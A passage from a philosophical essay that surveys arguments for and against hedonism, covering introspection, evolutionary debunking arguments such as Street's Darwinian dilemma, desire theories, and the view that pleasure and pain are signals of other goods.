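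An independently reliable process is one that doesn't need true moral beliefs as its input. Taking a friend's word on a moral question doesn't qualify, because it works only if the friend is right. To rule out other processes, Sinhababu points to disagreement and to evolution. Many societies have thought genocide permissible, and in Deuteronomy God commands it. When people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so the processes that produce most moral beliefs must often produce false ones. Evolution shaped our ways of forming moral beliefs to help our ancestors reproduce. There is no obvious reason why true moral beliefs would have helped them do that, and sharing their neighbours' false beliefs might have helped more.

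Critics most often attack the premise about introspection. Loudness and brightness are features of what an experience is like, but critics dispute whether goodness is too, so introspection's reliability about loudness doesn't settle whether it is reliable about goodness. Galileo's telescope, by contrast, showed the same kinds of features it had shown before, the shapes and positions of bodies, and later astronomers could check it with better instruments.

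The case against every other process depends on how one classifies processes. If "moral intuition" is a single process, disagreement about genocide counts against the intuition that friendship is good. It may not count against it if people judge friendship by a different process, since few societies have thought friendship worthless. Sinhababu allows that a second reliable process might exist, but says that anyone who proposes one must give evidence that it is reliable.

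Even if no such evidence turns up, it doesn't follow that pleasure is probably the only good thing. Suppose we have no reliable evidence about six other candidates, including knowledge, friendship and achievement, and give each only a one-in-five chance of being intrinsically good. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the six is intrinsically good is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. So something other than pleasure is probably good, even though each candidate on its own probably isn't. A hedonist could answer that simple theories deserve more confidence from the start. Sinhababu does appeal to simplicity when he later suggests that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, as water and H₂O are. But then his conclusion that only pleasure is good depends as much on simplicity as on introspection.

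He has a separate argument for critics who deny that introspection can detect moral value. If goodness and pleasure are the same thing, anyone who can detect pleasure can detect goodness. On his analysis, calling something good means that it should please every possible being with moral feelings. He holds that a feeling, like a visual experience, is as it should be when it is accurate. But creatures with different cultures and biologies take pleasure in different things. Their feelings of pleasure could all be accurate about the same thing only if accuracy consists in sameness, as when a quotation matches the original words or "vroom" sounds like a car. Feelings of pleasure match pleasure itself in this way, so pleasure is what should please everyone.

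Sinhababu's claim that a pleasant feeling is accurate when it resembles its object is doubtful. Many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. A thermometer, for example, can accurately read 30 degrees without looking hot. Sinhababu chooses resemblance because other accounts of accuracy would let different beings be right about different things, but this is a reason only for people who already believe that one moral standard holds for all possible beings.

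### Value as a felt quality

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, another philosopher who thinks we observe value in experience, holds that pleasant experience is intrinsically good by definition. She calls her view analytic hedonism because philosophers call statements that are true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried", analytic. According to Rawlette, a creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would have no idea what it is for something to be worth having for its own sake, even if it chased some things and avoided others.

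She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, and the only words that describe them are "good" and "bad". The scientist cannot describe these experiences accurately without evaluating them. If that is right, we can observe some facts about value.

G. E. Moore argued that no definition of this kind can work. He reasoned that "good" and "pleasant" cannot mean the same, because "Is pleasure good?" sounds like a real question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A pleasure can be bad because of what it leads to, and a tendency to enjoy torturing people is one of the worst traits anyone could have. So "not all pleasure is good" is true if "good" means useful, or good all things considered. She accepts that a torturer's enjoyment, taken purely as a feeling, is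 as good as an equally pleasant feeling from nursing an injured bird. If someone insisted that pleasant feelings are in themselves bad in every way, we would wonder whether they knew what "pleasant" means.

This explains why it is so hard to deny that pleasure is good, but it doesn't show that "intrinsically good" means "pleasant". If the two meant the same thing, "knowledge is good in itself, even when nobody enjoys it" would be a contradiction, like "married bachelor". Objective list theorists who say this may be mistaken, but they don't seem to be misusing words. Rawlette may be right that we first learn from pleasure what intrinsic value is, but the concept could still apply to other things, just as a child who learns the word "animal" from a dog may later find that it applies to fish.

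A hedonic utilitarian also has to get from "my pain is bad" to "everyone has a reason to prevent anyone's pain". Sinhababu generalises from his own case. He knows that his experiences of sound have volume, so he expects other people's to have it too, and he expects their pleasure to be good for the same reason. Rawlette adds that pain does not feel bad in a way that concerns only the sufferer. It seems to be something that anyone who can help has a reason to relieve. She also argues that a person is only a set of connected experiences and beliefs, and that the connection is too loose to explain why a future pain should matter only to the person who will feel it. An egoist could grant that your pain is as bad for you as his is for him, and still deny that he has a reason to relieve it. The comparison with volume does not answer this objection. Rawlette's arguments address it more directly,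 but an egoist may not recognise her description of how pain feels.

### Why a signal can also be what matters

Hedonists answer the charge that pleasure is only a proxy by distinguishing why it evolved from whether it is good. Parental love probably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but a mother who learns this has no reason to think her son matters only as a carrier of her genes. Likewise, hedonists think pain is bad because it hurts, even if it evolved because it warned of injury.

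The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a warning system that didn't hurt. People with leprosy lose feeling in their hands and feet and often injure them without noticing, so he made gloves and socks with sensors that indicated when the wearer was doing damage. The patients received the warnings and carried on. Brand's team then tried a version that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and patients switched it off rather than stop what they were doing. Rawlette concludes that a mind needs to represent danger with something that is itself bad. The failure of one device is weak evidence for a general claim about minds. But the patients' reactions illustrate that pain can work as a signal because of how it feels, so its usefulness as a signal isn't evidence that the feeling is unimportant.

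In *Hedonic Reasons as Ultimately Justifying and the Relevance of Neuroscience*, Katz accepts that pleasure and suffering probably track how well the body is doing. Young mammals survive partly because their carers can recognise their distress and respond with food and warmth. He thinks this is compatible with the distress being bad. If suffering really is bad, a carer who recognises it is learning about something bad as well as about the infant's need for food.

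The distinction between function and value holds, but it gives no reason to think that pleasure is good, since someone who thought revenge was good in itself could draw the same distinction. Hedonists instead rely on how obviously good pleasure seems, but evolution may explain why pleasure would seem good whether or not it is.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its causes had no connection with its truth. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes such an argument against realists, who think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone desires, approves of or judges. She first claims that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People everywhere tend to think that they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers,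 and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite tendencies, such as seeing danger as attractive or their offspring as enemies, would have left few descendants.

Street thinks selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks or a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. She doesn't suppose that genes contain moral judgements. Language and reflection came later, and people can reject what they feel inclined to do. Still, she thinks that if we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered judgements about killing infants would have been different. She describes the details of this history as speculative but thinks its outline is secure enough to support a conditional argument.

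Street asks the realist how this history relates to the truth about value. If there is no relation, she argues, relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our values are probably mistaken. She argues that reasoning would not correct these errors, because it always tests some values against others, and if evolution has distorted them all, the ones we use as tests are no better than the ones we are testing.

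Realists could instead hypothesise that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what was truly valuable, but Street thinks there is a better scientific explanation. Feeling that one ought to help a child in danger links a situation to a useful response, as happens when a hand pulls back from a hot surface or a Venus flytrap closes on an insect. The link would have been useful whether or not the feeling was correct, so biologists can explain it without mentioning truths about value. Street says this explanation is simpler and clearer than the realist's, and better accounts for the particular values people hold.

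A realist might say that the ability to recognise value was a by-product of some other ability, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably was. Street replies that recognising independent truths about value would take a specialised capacity, which is about as unlikely to arise by accident as an eye. She concludes that we should give up realism. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, evolution helped to make things valuable by shaping those attitudes, and there is no coincidence to explain.

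Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that realists can survive the dilemma whether a certain claim about value is true or false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already had. Applied to the claim that pleasure is good, the reasoning might go as follows. If pleasure is good, then selection pushed our ancestors towards something good when it made them seek pleasant things, although it was never sensitive to goodness. If pleasure isn't good, many of our values are mistaken, and a realist should accept that. This doesn't prove that pleasure is good, but to show that selection misled us about pleasure, a critic would need a reason other than the dilemma to think that pleasure isn't good.

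Street treats physical pain separately, because its badness is the example that most tempts people towards realism. She asks the realist to say what pain is, and considers two answers. If pain is a type of sensation that someone could enjoy, then a patient with a broken leg could take a drug that makes him like it. It is hard to believe that the sensation would still give him a reason to end it, though he would have other reasons to let his leg heal. If instead nothing counts as pain unless the creature that has it is inclined to stop it, then, Street argues, its badness depends on that inclination, which she counts as an evaluative attitude.

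A hedonist should agree with her about the patient, because he isn't suffering. Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, separates the sensation of pain from the aversion to it, much as Kozuch does. He locates the badness in the whole experience of having a sensation and being averse to it. Someone having that experience would be badly off even if everyone, himself included, judged otherwise, and even if the pain was too brief for him to form any desire about it. The badness therefore depends on a raw reaction to the sensation, not on anyone's opinion of that reaction. Bartle concedes that this is a less pure form of realism than some. It is enough for a hedonist, who needs it to be possible for people to be wrong about what is good but doesn't claim that pain would be bad if nobody minded it. Whether the view counts as realism depends largely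 on what counts as an attitude.

### Debunking the rivals of utilitarianism

In 2012 the utilitarian philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolutionary explanations undermine many of the moral beliefs that conflict with utilitarianism, but not the belief at its centre. Bramble (2017) sets out their reasoning in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*. Many people think it is wrong for adult siblings to have sex even if both consent, but natural selection explains this belief so well that we need not suppose it is true. The same might apply to the belief that we owe more to relatives than to strangers, or that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

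De Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted to defend Sidgwick's principle that each of us must give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller or harder to know or achieve. People who lived by this principle would have spent time and food on strangers instead of on their own children, so natural selection can hardly have favoured it directly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we discovered it by reasoning. Reason evolved because it solved practical problems, but creatures that have it can also use it to discover truths that don't help them survive.

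Their argument depends on the kind of by-product explanation that Street rejects. They have a partial answer, since the ability they rely on is general reasoning rather than a special faculty for detecting value. People who do higher mathematics also use an evolved ability to reach truths that did not help their ancestors. But mathematicians can prove their results, and it is less clear how anyone could show that a principle about whose good matters is a discovery.

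In 2014 the philosopher Guy Kahane objected that telling people to count everyone's wellbeing equally gives them no guidance until they know what wellbeing is. Utilitarians usually think that it includes pleasure and that pain detracts from it, but Kahane thinks evolution can explain these beliefs more easily than almost any others. If that explanation discredits them, he says, utilitarianism becomes "entirely idle", because we cannot identify what we are supposed to maximise. Some odd beliefs about the good life might survive, such as the belief that it consists in ascetic contemplation, but a utilitarian who kept only those would be maximising something that few people want.

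The objection challenges anyone who uses debunking arguments selectively. Sinhababu, who also uses them to discredit other moral beliefs, would answer that we learn that pleasure is good through introspection, which we can confirm is reliable on other subjects. Kahane could accept that introspection is reliable but question whether it produces the belief that pleasure is good. We may instead be introspecting on a feeling that evolution made us want, and calling it good because we want it.

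### Whether evolution explains away the badness of pain

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answered that the belief that pain is bad would have given no evolutionary advantage, because pain already motivates us without it. A rabbit with no beliefs about value still pulls its foot from a thorn. By contrast, some people feel attracted to relatives, so a belief that incest is wrong might have changed their behaviour. Bramble agrees, and suggests that the belief that pain is bad could have done harm if it made people too concerned with immediate relief to look after their children or their own long-term interests.

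This answers only the simplest version of Kahane's objection. Evolution could have made us hate pain, and that hatred could have led us to believe that pain is bad. The belief would then be a by-product, but its causes would be as unconnected to its truth as if selection had favoured it directly. Bramble recognises this, so he asks whether selection explains the hatred and compares three possible histories.

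| Where things started | What selection then produced | Effect on the belief that pain is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Injury already hurt | Hatred of pain, because creatures that hated it avoided injury | Debunks it |
| Creatures already hated pain | Injuries that hurt, because creatures that felt pain when injured avoided injury | Leaves open that they hated pain because it is bad |
| Neither was in place | Both together, as an economical way to avoid many dangers | Debunks it |

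Bramble favours the view that creatures already hated pain, and that natural selection made use of this by attaching pain to cuts and burns. On this view, even a simple animal might notice that something bad is happening when it is in pain. He admits that the debunking argument succeeds if pain and the hatred of it evolved together. But he argues against this possibility because evolution could have made us hate any feeling, whereas pain seems worth hating because of what it is like.

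That argument is weak because it treats the awfulness of pain as separate from our aversion to it. If the awfulness partly consists in the aversion, any sensation that evolution made us averse to in that way would have felt awful and seemed worth hating. Bramble also doesn't make clear how badness could cause an animal to hate anything, and he mentions, but doesn't explore, the possibility that the original hatred came from neither selection nor the badness of pain. The hypothesis that pain and aversion evolved together needs no such unexplained influence. It seems the better hypothesis on present evidence, so the belief that pain is bad probably has an evolutionary explanation.

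Bartle grants this, but argues that the explanation doesn't undermine the belief. He contrasts the belief with moral judgements that depend on emotion. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a case of incest between siblings in which pregnancy and harm to either sibling were ruled out. Most still said it was wrong, and when their reasons failed, they often said that it just was. Haidt concluded that disgust had produced the judgement and that the reasons came afterwards. If so, evolution could have misled these people through the emotion on which their judgement of the act depends.

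According to Bartle, we experience our own pains directly. Someone who wakes with a mousetrap on his toe feels how bad it is before he has time to be angry or afraid. A patient facing an operation without anaesthetic is afraid because she knows how bad it will feel, so her judgment doesn't come from her fear. A critic could reply that aversion distorts our judgments about pain, as disgust distorted the judgments of Haidt's subjects. Bartle answers that aversion is part of the experience we are judging, so it cannot be an outside influence that distorts the judgment.

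Bartle also imagines aliens who feel the sensation of pain but don't mind it, because avoiding it never helped their ancestors survive. He thinks that if scientists manipulated an alien's nervous system so that it felt what a human feels during an electric shock, including the aversion, this would harm the alien, even though its evolution had given it no reason to care about such experiences. Most readers will probably agree, but their intuition comes from minds with a human evolutionary history, so it cannot show that the badness of aversion is independent of that history.

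Bartle does establish that we are in a much better position to judge our own pains than most other things we call bad. We can be wrong about the effects of a law or a stranger's motives, but it is hard to be wrong about whether a burn hurts. It is not obvious, though, that we can judge as directly whether the pain is bad independently of what we think.

Katz tries to close this gap by asking what mistake we would be making in thinking that pleasure is good. Philosophers who think value is an illusion often say that we project our feelings onto the world, so an act that disgusts us seems disgusting in itself. This explanation is harder to apply to pleasure than to an act, because the feeling we would be projecting is the thing we call good. Katz also challenges the claim that a world without value is a simpler hypothesis. If a brain state, the pleasure and its goodness are one thing under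 three descriptions, a scientist who recognises the goodness doesn't have to assume that anything extra exists.

Street could reply that we mistake our own wanting for a fact about the thing we want. Katz thinks this is true of some pleasures but not others, because wanting and liking can occur separately. An addict can satisfy a craving without feeling pleasure, so the value of a pleasure seems to lie in how it feels and not in the satisfaction of a desire. This counts against the view that pleasure is good only because we want it, but less against the view that liking is itself an evolved attitude. Katz acknowledges that his own account may be only a rival "just-so story", and he thinks we have to better understand how feeling, thought and motivation fit together before we can decide.

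### Escaping through a desire theory

A utilitarian can also meet Kahane's objection by changing the theory of wellbeing. She can hold that moral truths are objective, including the principle that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, but adopt a desire theory, on which what is good for a person depends on what that person wants. Evolution shaped many of people's wants, but on this theory that doesn't distort their beliefs about their own good, because their wants make those beliefs true. If evolution had made people want pain, they would have been right to think that pain was good for them.

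A desire theorist still believes one thing about wellbeing that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, namely that getting what one wants is good. If natural selection produced that belief too, Kahane's objection applies again. But selection may not have produced it. Desires for food and safety already move people to act, so an extra belief that satisfying desires is good would have added little. Satisfying some desires, such as a craving for too much food, also reduces fitness. People may instead have generalised from particular cases in which getting what they wanted seemed good for them. This is speculation about prehistory, as is much of the debate.

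There is also an independent reason to make wellbeing depend on attitudes while denying that morality does, so this needn't be special pleading. It seems strange to say that something is good for a woman if she would find nothing attractive in it, however well she understood it, whereas it doesn't seem strange to call a murder wrong even though the murderer had no desire to avoid it.

This reply keeps utilitarianism but gives up hedonism. On a desire theory, a composer who wanted a performance can benefit from it without hearing it, which a hedonist cannot accept. Those who think that an experience is pleasant when the person having it likes it can take a halfway position, on which wellbeing depends on the attitude of liking one's present experience. They would avoid Kahane's objection in much the same way, but they would have to give up the idea that pleasure would be good whatever attitudes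 people had.

Desire theories have problems of their own. Katz describes someone so depressed that he has lost every desire that treatment would serve. If all his reasons come from his desires, he has no reason to accept a treatment that would end his misery. Desire theorists can appeal to what he would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly, but Katz imagines a depression so deep that he would lack those desires even then. A hedonist can give a simpler answer, that he has reason to accept the treatment because it would end his suffering.

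### How much introspection can show

Lukas Gloor, a critic of moral realism, thinks that hedonists conclude more from introspection than it supports. He distinguishes two claims that "pleasure is good" might express. The weaker claim, which almost everyone accepts, is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it. The stronger claim is that more pleasure is always better, that no experience without pleasure is worth wanting for itself, and that anyone who fails to value a pleasure is making a mistake. Hedonist realists need the stronger claim, but a person can't learn how everyone should treat pleasure throughout their lives by attending to what a pleasure feels like.

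Gloor suspects that hedonists notice how strongly they value pleasure and mistake this for a property of the pleasure. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how much other people share one's attitudes the false consensus effect. Gloor offers himself as a counterexample, saying he wouldn't put in a great deal of effort to secure millions of years of happiness for himself, though he will work hard for other people. He doesn't think pleasure feels any different to him than it does to a hedonist. If two people can have the same experience and disagree about whether to maximise it, the experience alone doesn't settle who is right.

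Sinhababu treats widespread disagreement as a sign that a process is unreliable, so he can't easily reply that people also disagree about physics and there is still a truth about it. If careful people introspect on pleasure and reach opposite views about whether everyone should maximise it, that is evidence, by his own test, that introspection is unreliable on that question. His best response is to claim only that introspection shows pleasure to be good in some way. Nearly everyone who introspects agrees on that, and the disagreement is about whether anything else is good too. But the case for hedonism then depends entirely on the premise that no other source of moral belief is reliable.

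Gloor also objects that an earlier version of the argument presupposes moral realism. That version assumes that some source of moral belief must be reliable, and concludes that it is introspection because every other source fails. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has no reason to accept that assumption. The objection is less damaging to the 2023 version, in which Sinhababu argues directly for introspection from its record on other subjects, though the doubt about whether that record extends to value remains.

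Gloor accepts that people may still adopt hedonism as their own goal, or devote themselves to making others happy, without believing that hedonism is objectively true. They can agree with Street about how evolution shaped our values and still care about pleasure and pain. But they have no grounds to say that a scholar who would give up some happiness for knowledge is mistaken about her own good.

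## The view that feelings are signals of something else that matters

Many critics of hedonism agree that pleasure and pain deserve close attention, but think these feelings matter mainly because they indicate something else, such as whether a person is getting what she wants or has real friends. On this signal view, making her happier without improving what her happiness indicates does her little good. Gloor objected only that hedonists cannot prove their view, whereas supporters of the signal view say that hedonists are trying to improve the wrong thing.

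### Feelings as grades

In *Against maximizing happiness*, the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder compares feelings to school grades, with part of the brain grading a person on her performance in life. He thinks happiness and suffering are reasonably good measures of how well the world is doing, and that it makes sense to check a project's results against them. But he thinks Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure) applies to them as it does to grades, so they should not become the target.

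These grades can be wrong because the brain often cannot tell what is best or what an action will lead to in the long run. Depression and mania also bias its judgement. Putting off work can feel better than doing it, even to someone who cares about the work. People can also cheat by taking a drug that makes them euphoric while their lives stay miserable. Lieder compares this to fighting global warming by tinkering with thermometers.

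He then imagines a button that would maximise a woman's happiness by stimulating the reward centres of her brain for the rest of her life. She would do nothing but feel pleasure, and would never achieve any of the goals she cared about. Lieder asks whether, on her deathbed, she would thank the person who pressed it or be angry with them. A hedonist can easily answer the literal question, because a woman in permanent bliss would not be angry about anything. The question is harder if we ask her beforehand, while she still has her goals.

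The comparison with grades works well for cheating but badly for depression. Suppose a doctor does her job well, has a loving family and is severely depressed. In Lieder's terms, her feelings are like unfairly low grades. Correcting a student's grade doesn't add to what the student has learned, but a drug that lifts the doctor's depression makes her much better off, even if her work and family stay the same. Lieder could reply that the doctor wanted the misery to stop, so relief was itself one of her goals. That is a good answer, but it makes her feelings part of what matters and not only a measure of it.

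### What an emotion is about

Another argument for the signal view is that many emotions are about something. A mother who grieves for her son wants him back, and a pill that ended her grief would not bring him back. Something similar may be true of animals. If a farmer separates a cow from her calf, a sedative might calm the cow without giving her the calf she wants.

In *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, the philosopher Berislav Marušić separates what grief is about from what it does for the griever. His mother died unexpectedly at 55, and his quick recovery surprised him. Someone designing a character for a role-playing game would want it to grieve for its friends, since a character without such feelings would have no friends. But the grief should be short, because the character has to survive the next battle. Marušić thinks this explanation of why brief grief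 is useful changes the subject, because people in mourning are concerned with the person who died and not with their own resilience.

This supports the idea that a feeling can point to something beyond itself, but it also counts against the idea that a feeling's strength shows how much its object matters. Marušić's grief for his mother faded although she was still dead and still mattered to him, and he thinks it was all right that it faded. *On the Appropriateness of Grief to Its Object* contrasts Marušić's view that grief's object is someone's being dead with Moller's view that it is the fact that there has been a loss. Neither of these objects changes over time as grief does.

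In *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, Cholbi thinks grief is about the loss of the relationship as it was before the death. He thinks it alerts us to a threat to our practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments through which we understand ourselves. If so, grief might fade as the mourner rebuilds that identity. But the strength of the grief would then indicate how much rebuilding remains, not how much the dead person matters.

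People who think desires matter may mean that satisfying desires is good, or that the things people desire are good. Brian Tomasik illustrates the difference in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) with the preference that 2 + 2 = 4. Giving everybody this preference makes the world better if what matters is satisfying preferences, but achieves nothing if what matters is the content of people's existing preferences. The table applies these views, and hedonism, to a mother whose son is missing at sea.

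| What counts | Her son comes home | She wrongly believes he is home | A drug stops her wanting him home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her feelings | Good for her | Just as good, if it feels the same | Good, if it ends her distress |
| Satisfied desires | Good for her | No gain, as her desire remains unsatisfied | Removes a frustrated desire but satisfies nothing |
| The things she wants | Good for her | No gain, as he is still missing | No gain by the standard of what she wanted |

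The mother would presumably reject both the deception and the drug. A hedonic utilitarian can explain much of this. Her son's happiness counts too, so rescuing him is better than telling her a comforting lie. Hedonism is also a theory of what is good for her, not of what she cares about, so it allows that she might gladly give up her own wellbeing for his. But a hedonist must still deny that a perfect deception is bad for her.

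The philosopher Tobias Fuchs proposed a test that seems to show that being deceived is bad for us. On his test, if a fact about someone makes compassion for her fitting, then that fact makes her badly off. Compassion seems fitting for people whom others have deceived, even when they are happy. Fanciullo replies in *Do Fitting Emotions Tell Us Anything About Well-Being?* that compassion can seem fitting for someone who isn't badly off, and that we learn little from the test that we don't already know. I think he is right, since a hedonist who doubts that deception harms a happy person will also doubt that compassion for her is fitting.

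Some feelings don't point to something beyond themselves the way grief does. *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* defines suffering as an unpleasant feeling together with a desire not to be having it. On this definition, everyone who suffers has a desire about the feeling itself. For someone with toothache, this may be the only relevant desire, and a painkiller satisfies it. The grieving mother may also want relief, but she has a stronger desire about her son.

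Some philosophers think that painful emotions can be worth having. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni led a University of Geneva research project, *Feel Bad, Live Well ! The Value of Negative Emotions for Well-being*, which aimed to defend the claim that emotions have value apart from how they feel and what they lead to. If that is true of grief, the mother would lose something good by taking a pill that removed it. A hedonist would have to explain the mother's reluctance to take the pill in some other way, for example by her love for her son.

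### A pill for the joy of discovery

The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would replace actual discovery. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told Stock that he would never take such pills himself. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to try one.

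In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that people value many things besides happiness. He accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness is their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he feels less pain, but he may care more about finishing what he is writing. To show that happiness is all we value, one would have to show that it is the only consequence that matters to us, not just that it plays a part in every decision, or even the largest part.

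Yudkowsky would also refuse to enter a simulated world and fall in love with a mindless imitation of a person, even if he could take another pill to forget that it was an imitation. He cares whether people reach a happy future through their own efforts or because someone manipulated them, even if they could never find out which.

These refusals show that Yudkowsky does not aim only at happiness, but they are weaker evidence about what is good for him. People often care about things other than their own wellbeing, so a hedonist could say that the pill would make his life better even though he doesn't want it. Yudkowsky is mainly arguing against the claim that all our values reduce to happiness, and a sincere refusal is good evidence against that claim.

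*Thou Art Godshatter*, also from 2007, explains how people came to value so many things. Natural selection could have produced creatures that cared only about their fitness. They would eat because they believed they needed food to reproduce, give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their prospects, and have no use for contraception if they could reproduce successfully. But no human had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and earlier animals could not plan for such distant results. An animal can learn to return to a tree whose apples taste good, even though it cannot work out that eating sugary food in autumn will give it the fat to survive the winter and mate in spring.

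Selection therefore attached rewards to fairly direct results of an animal's behaviour that tended to lead, through many steps, to offspring. Food and sex became rewarding, as did helping siblings, forming alliances and discovering important truths. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding, because this required a much simpler change than rebuilding their brains around fitness. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". People now pursue chocolate, music and knowledge whether or not these help them reproduce.

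This explains why people pursue many things, but it doesn't show that they value each of them as an end. In Yudkowsky's account, selection gave animals rewards, and early humans then worked out how to obtain them. A hedonist could say that getting any of the things people pursue is good because it feels good. People sometimes want things they don't enjoy, so pleasure can't explain every pursuit, but in those cases it is less clear that they benefit from succeeding. The evolutionary story is compatible with many final values or with one final value that has many sources. The stronger evidence for many final values is that people like Yudkowsky refuse the pill.

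### What feelings might indicate

Biology suggests that feelings indicate fitness. This explains why injuries hurt and sex is pleasant, but almost nobody thinks that fitness is what makes a life good. Yudkowsky writes that if people cared only about fitness, women past childbearing age would look after their grandchildren until they became so ill that they used up more than they contributed, and would then kill themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers two scenarios in which evolution combined with advanced technology leads in directions that he thinks we should regard as highly undesirable. Supporters of the signal view therefore need an ethical argument that what matters is something else that feelings signal.

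Lieder tentatively suggests that the target should be empowering beings to achieve their goals, including goals they have never put into words. This would explain why success usually feels good, and why drug-induced euphoria seems empty when it brings someone no closer to anything she wants. It would also explain objections to acts whose effects nobody feels. Tomasik imagines a visitor who notices a friend's private diary while she is in the shower. A hedonic utilitarian might say it was fine to read it if he could be sure that she would never find out and that it would not affect their relationship or his later behaviour. But reading it would still go against her wishes.

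People can game goals much as they can game feelings. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. She argues that changing the preference sometimes seems right. But if the aim is for people to achieve their goals, an adviser could succeed by persuading a talented student to want only what she already has. Lieder could reply that the student's original goals are the ones that count, but people often outgrow their goals. A boy who wants to be a palaeontologist may grow up to prefer another career, and it seems odd to say that this is bad for him.

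Tomasik, who gives this example, suggests that the boy always wanted to do what would make him happy, and was mistaken only about what that was. If so, his goal was a proxy for happiness, which reverses Lieder's claim that happiness is a measure of progress towards goals. Tomasik's explanation seems right for many goals. People who want to move to California for the weather usually expect to enjoy it, and might lose interest if they knew they would not. The explanation is less convincing for a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true, even if the answer will disappoint her.

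Evolution also produced many of our goals, and it explains why people want status or children at least as easily as it explains why they enjoy them. If pleasure doesn't matter because it evolved as a stand-in for fitness, then achieving these goals doesn't matter either. Yudkowsky accepts that evolution gave him his tastes for novelty and challenge, and asks, "So what?" That response is reasonable, but a hedonist can give it about pleasure too.

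Feelings might instead indicate the things that objective list theorists think are good for people. An article about the complexity of human values on LessWrong, an online forum, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list is open-ended and includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, achievement, freedom and a good reputation. If happiness indicates goods like these, we can explain why a man who delights in friends who secretly despise him seems unfortunate. He has the feeling that usually comes with friendship but lacks the friendship itself. We can also explain how a life with little happiness can still go well in some respects.

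An objective list is harder to justify than hedonism, because its defenders need a reason to include each item and some way to tell when the list is complete. A hedonist can give a single reason why friendship and beauty are good for people, that people enjoy them. Feelings are also poor indicators of many items on the list, since a hot bath may feel much better than understanding a difficult proof. Frankena's list also includes pleasure and happiness, and if they are good in themselves, they cannot be merely signs of the other goods.

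Evolution raises the same problem for lists as for goals. The LessWrong article suggests that selection pressures turned into separate psychological drives, which keep working even when they no longer help anyone reproduce. This would explain why people value friendship and knowledge even if neither is good in itself. List theorists can answer that the origin of a value doesn't settle whether it is correct, but then they have no reason to single out pleasure because of its origin.

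### Goods that nobody enjoys

Hedonists reply to the signal view with cases in which people have the goods that feelings are said to signal but don't enjoy them. Two friends might never take any pleasure in each other's company, or a scholar might find everything she knows tedious. Hedonists think the friendship and the knowledge benefit these people only through any pleasure they bring later or any suffering they prevent.

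Yudkowsky concedes part of this. He says that a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a closed room would not be valuable if no one ever saw them, and that everything he values involves people and their experiences at some point. But he thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. The hedonist's examples don't refute him, because he agrees that a joyless discovery lacks something important. He denies that joy is enough without a real discovery, and showing that joy is necessary doesn't show that it is sufficient.

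The philosophers Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet take a related position in *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness*. They distinguish happiness, a favourable state of mind, from wellbeing, a kind of value. Philosophers say an emotion fits its object when the object is as the emotion presents it, so fear fits a dangerous dog but not a gentle one. If wellbeing is fitting happiness, joy at a discovery that never happened would not count in the same way as joy at a real one.

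In *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025), the philosopher Daniel Pallies describes a case in which valuing something without enjoying it seems to bring no benefit. Eva's parents told her that walking to work through the park was better than walking through the city, and she accepted this without thinking. As an adult she values the walks and believes they are good for her, but she takes no pleasure in the walks, the park or having finished. Pallies thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing the walks and forgot that she ever had.

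A walk in the park is minor, so the case may not show much about a person's central projects. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines creatures he calls Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel pleasure or displeasure. They may still want to advance science or help others. Chalmers thinks such goals could matter to them, and if he is right, a good life doesn't require enjoyment.

Pallies tests this by imagining three people collecting rare flowers. The first has ordinary feelings of hope and disappointment. The second behaves the same way but experiences only sights and sounds, as if she were calmly watching a film of herself. She doesn't seem to care about the flowers, even if she smiles when she finds one. The third is a Vulcan. Pallies asks what the Vulcan experiences that makes her care more than the second collector does. The philosopher Luke Roelofs suggests that things might appear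 good or attractive to the Vulcan without any pleasure, but Pallies asks what that would be like. This is a fair challenge, though difficulty in describing an experience is only weak evidence that it cannot exist.

### Giving weight to both pleasure and desire

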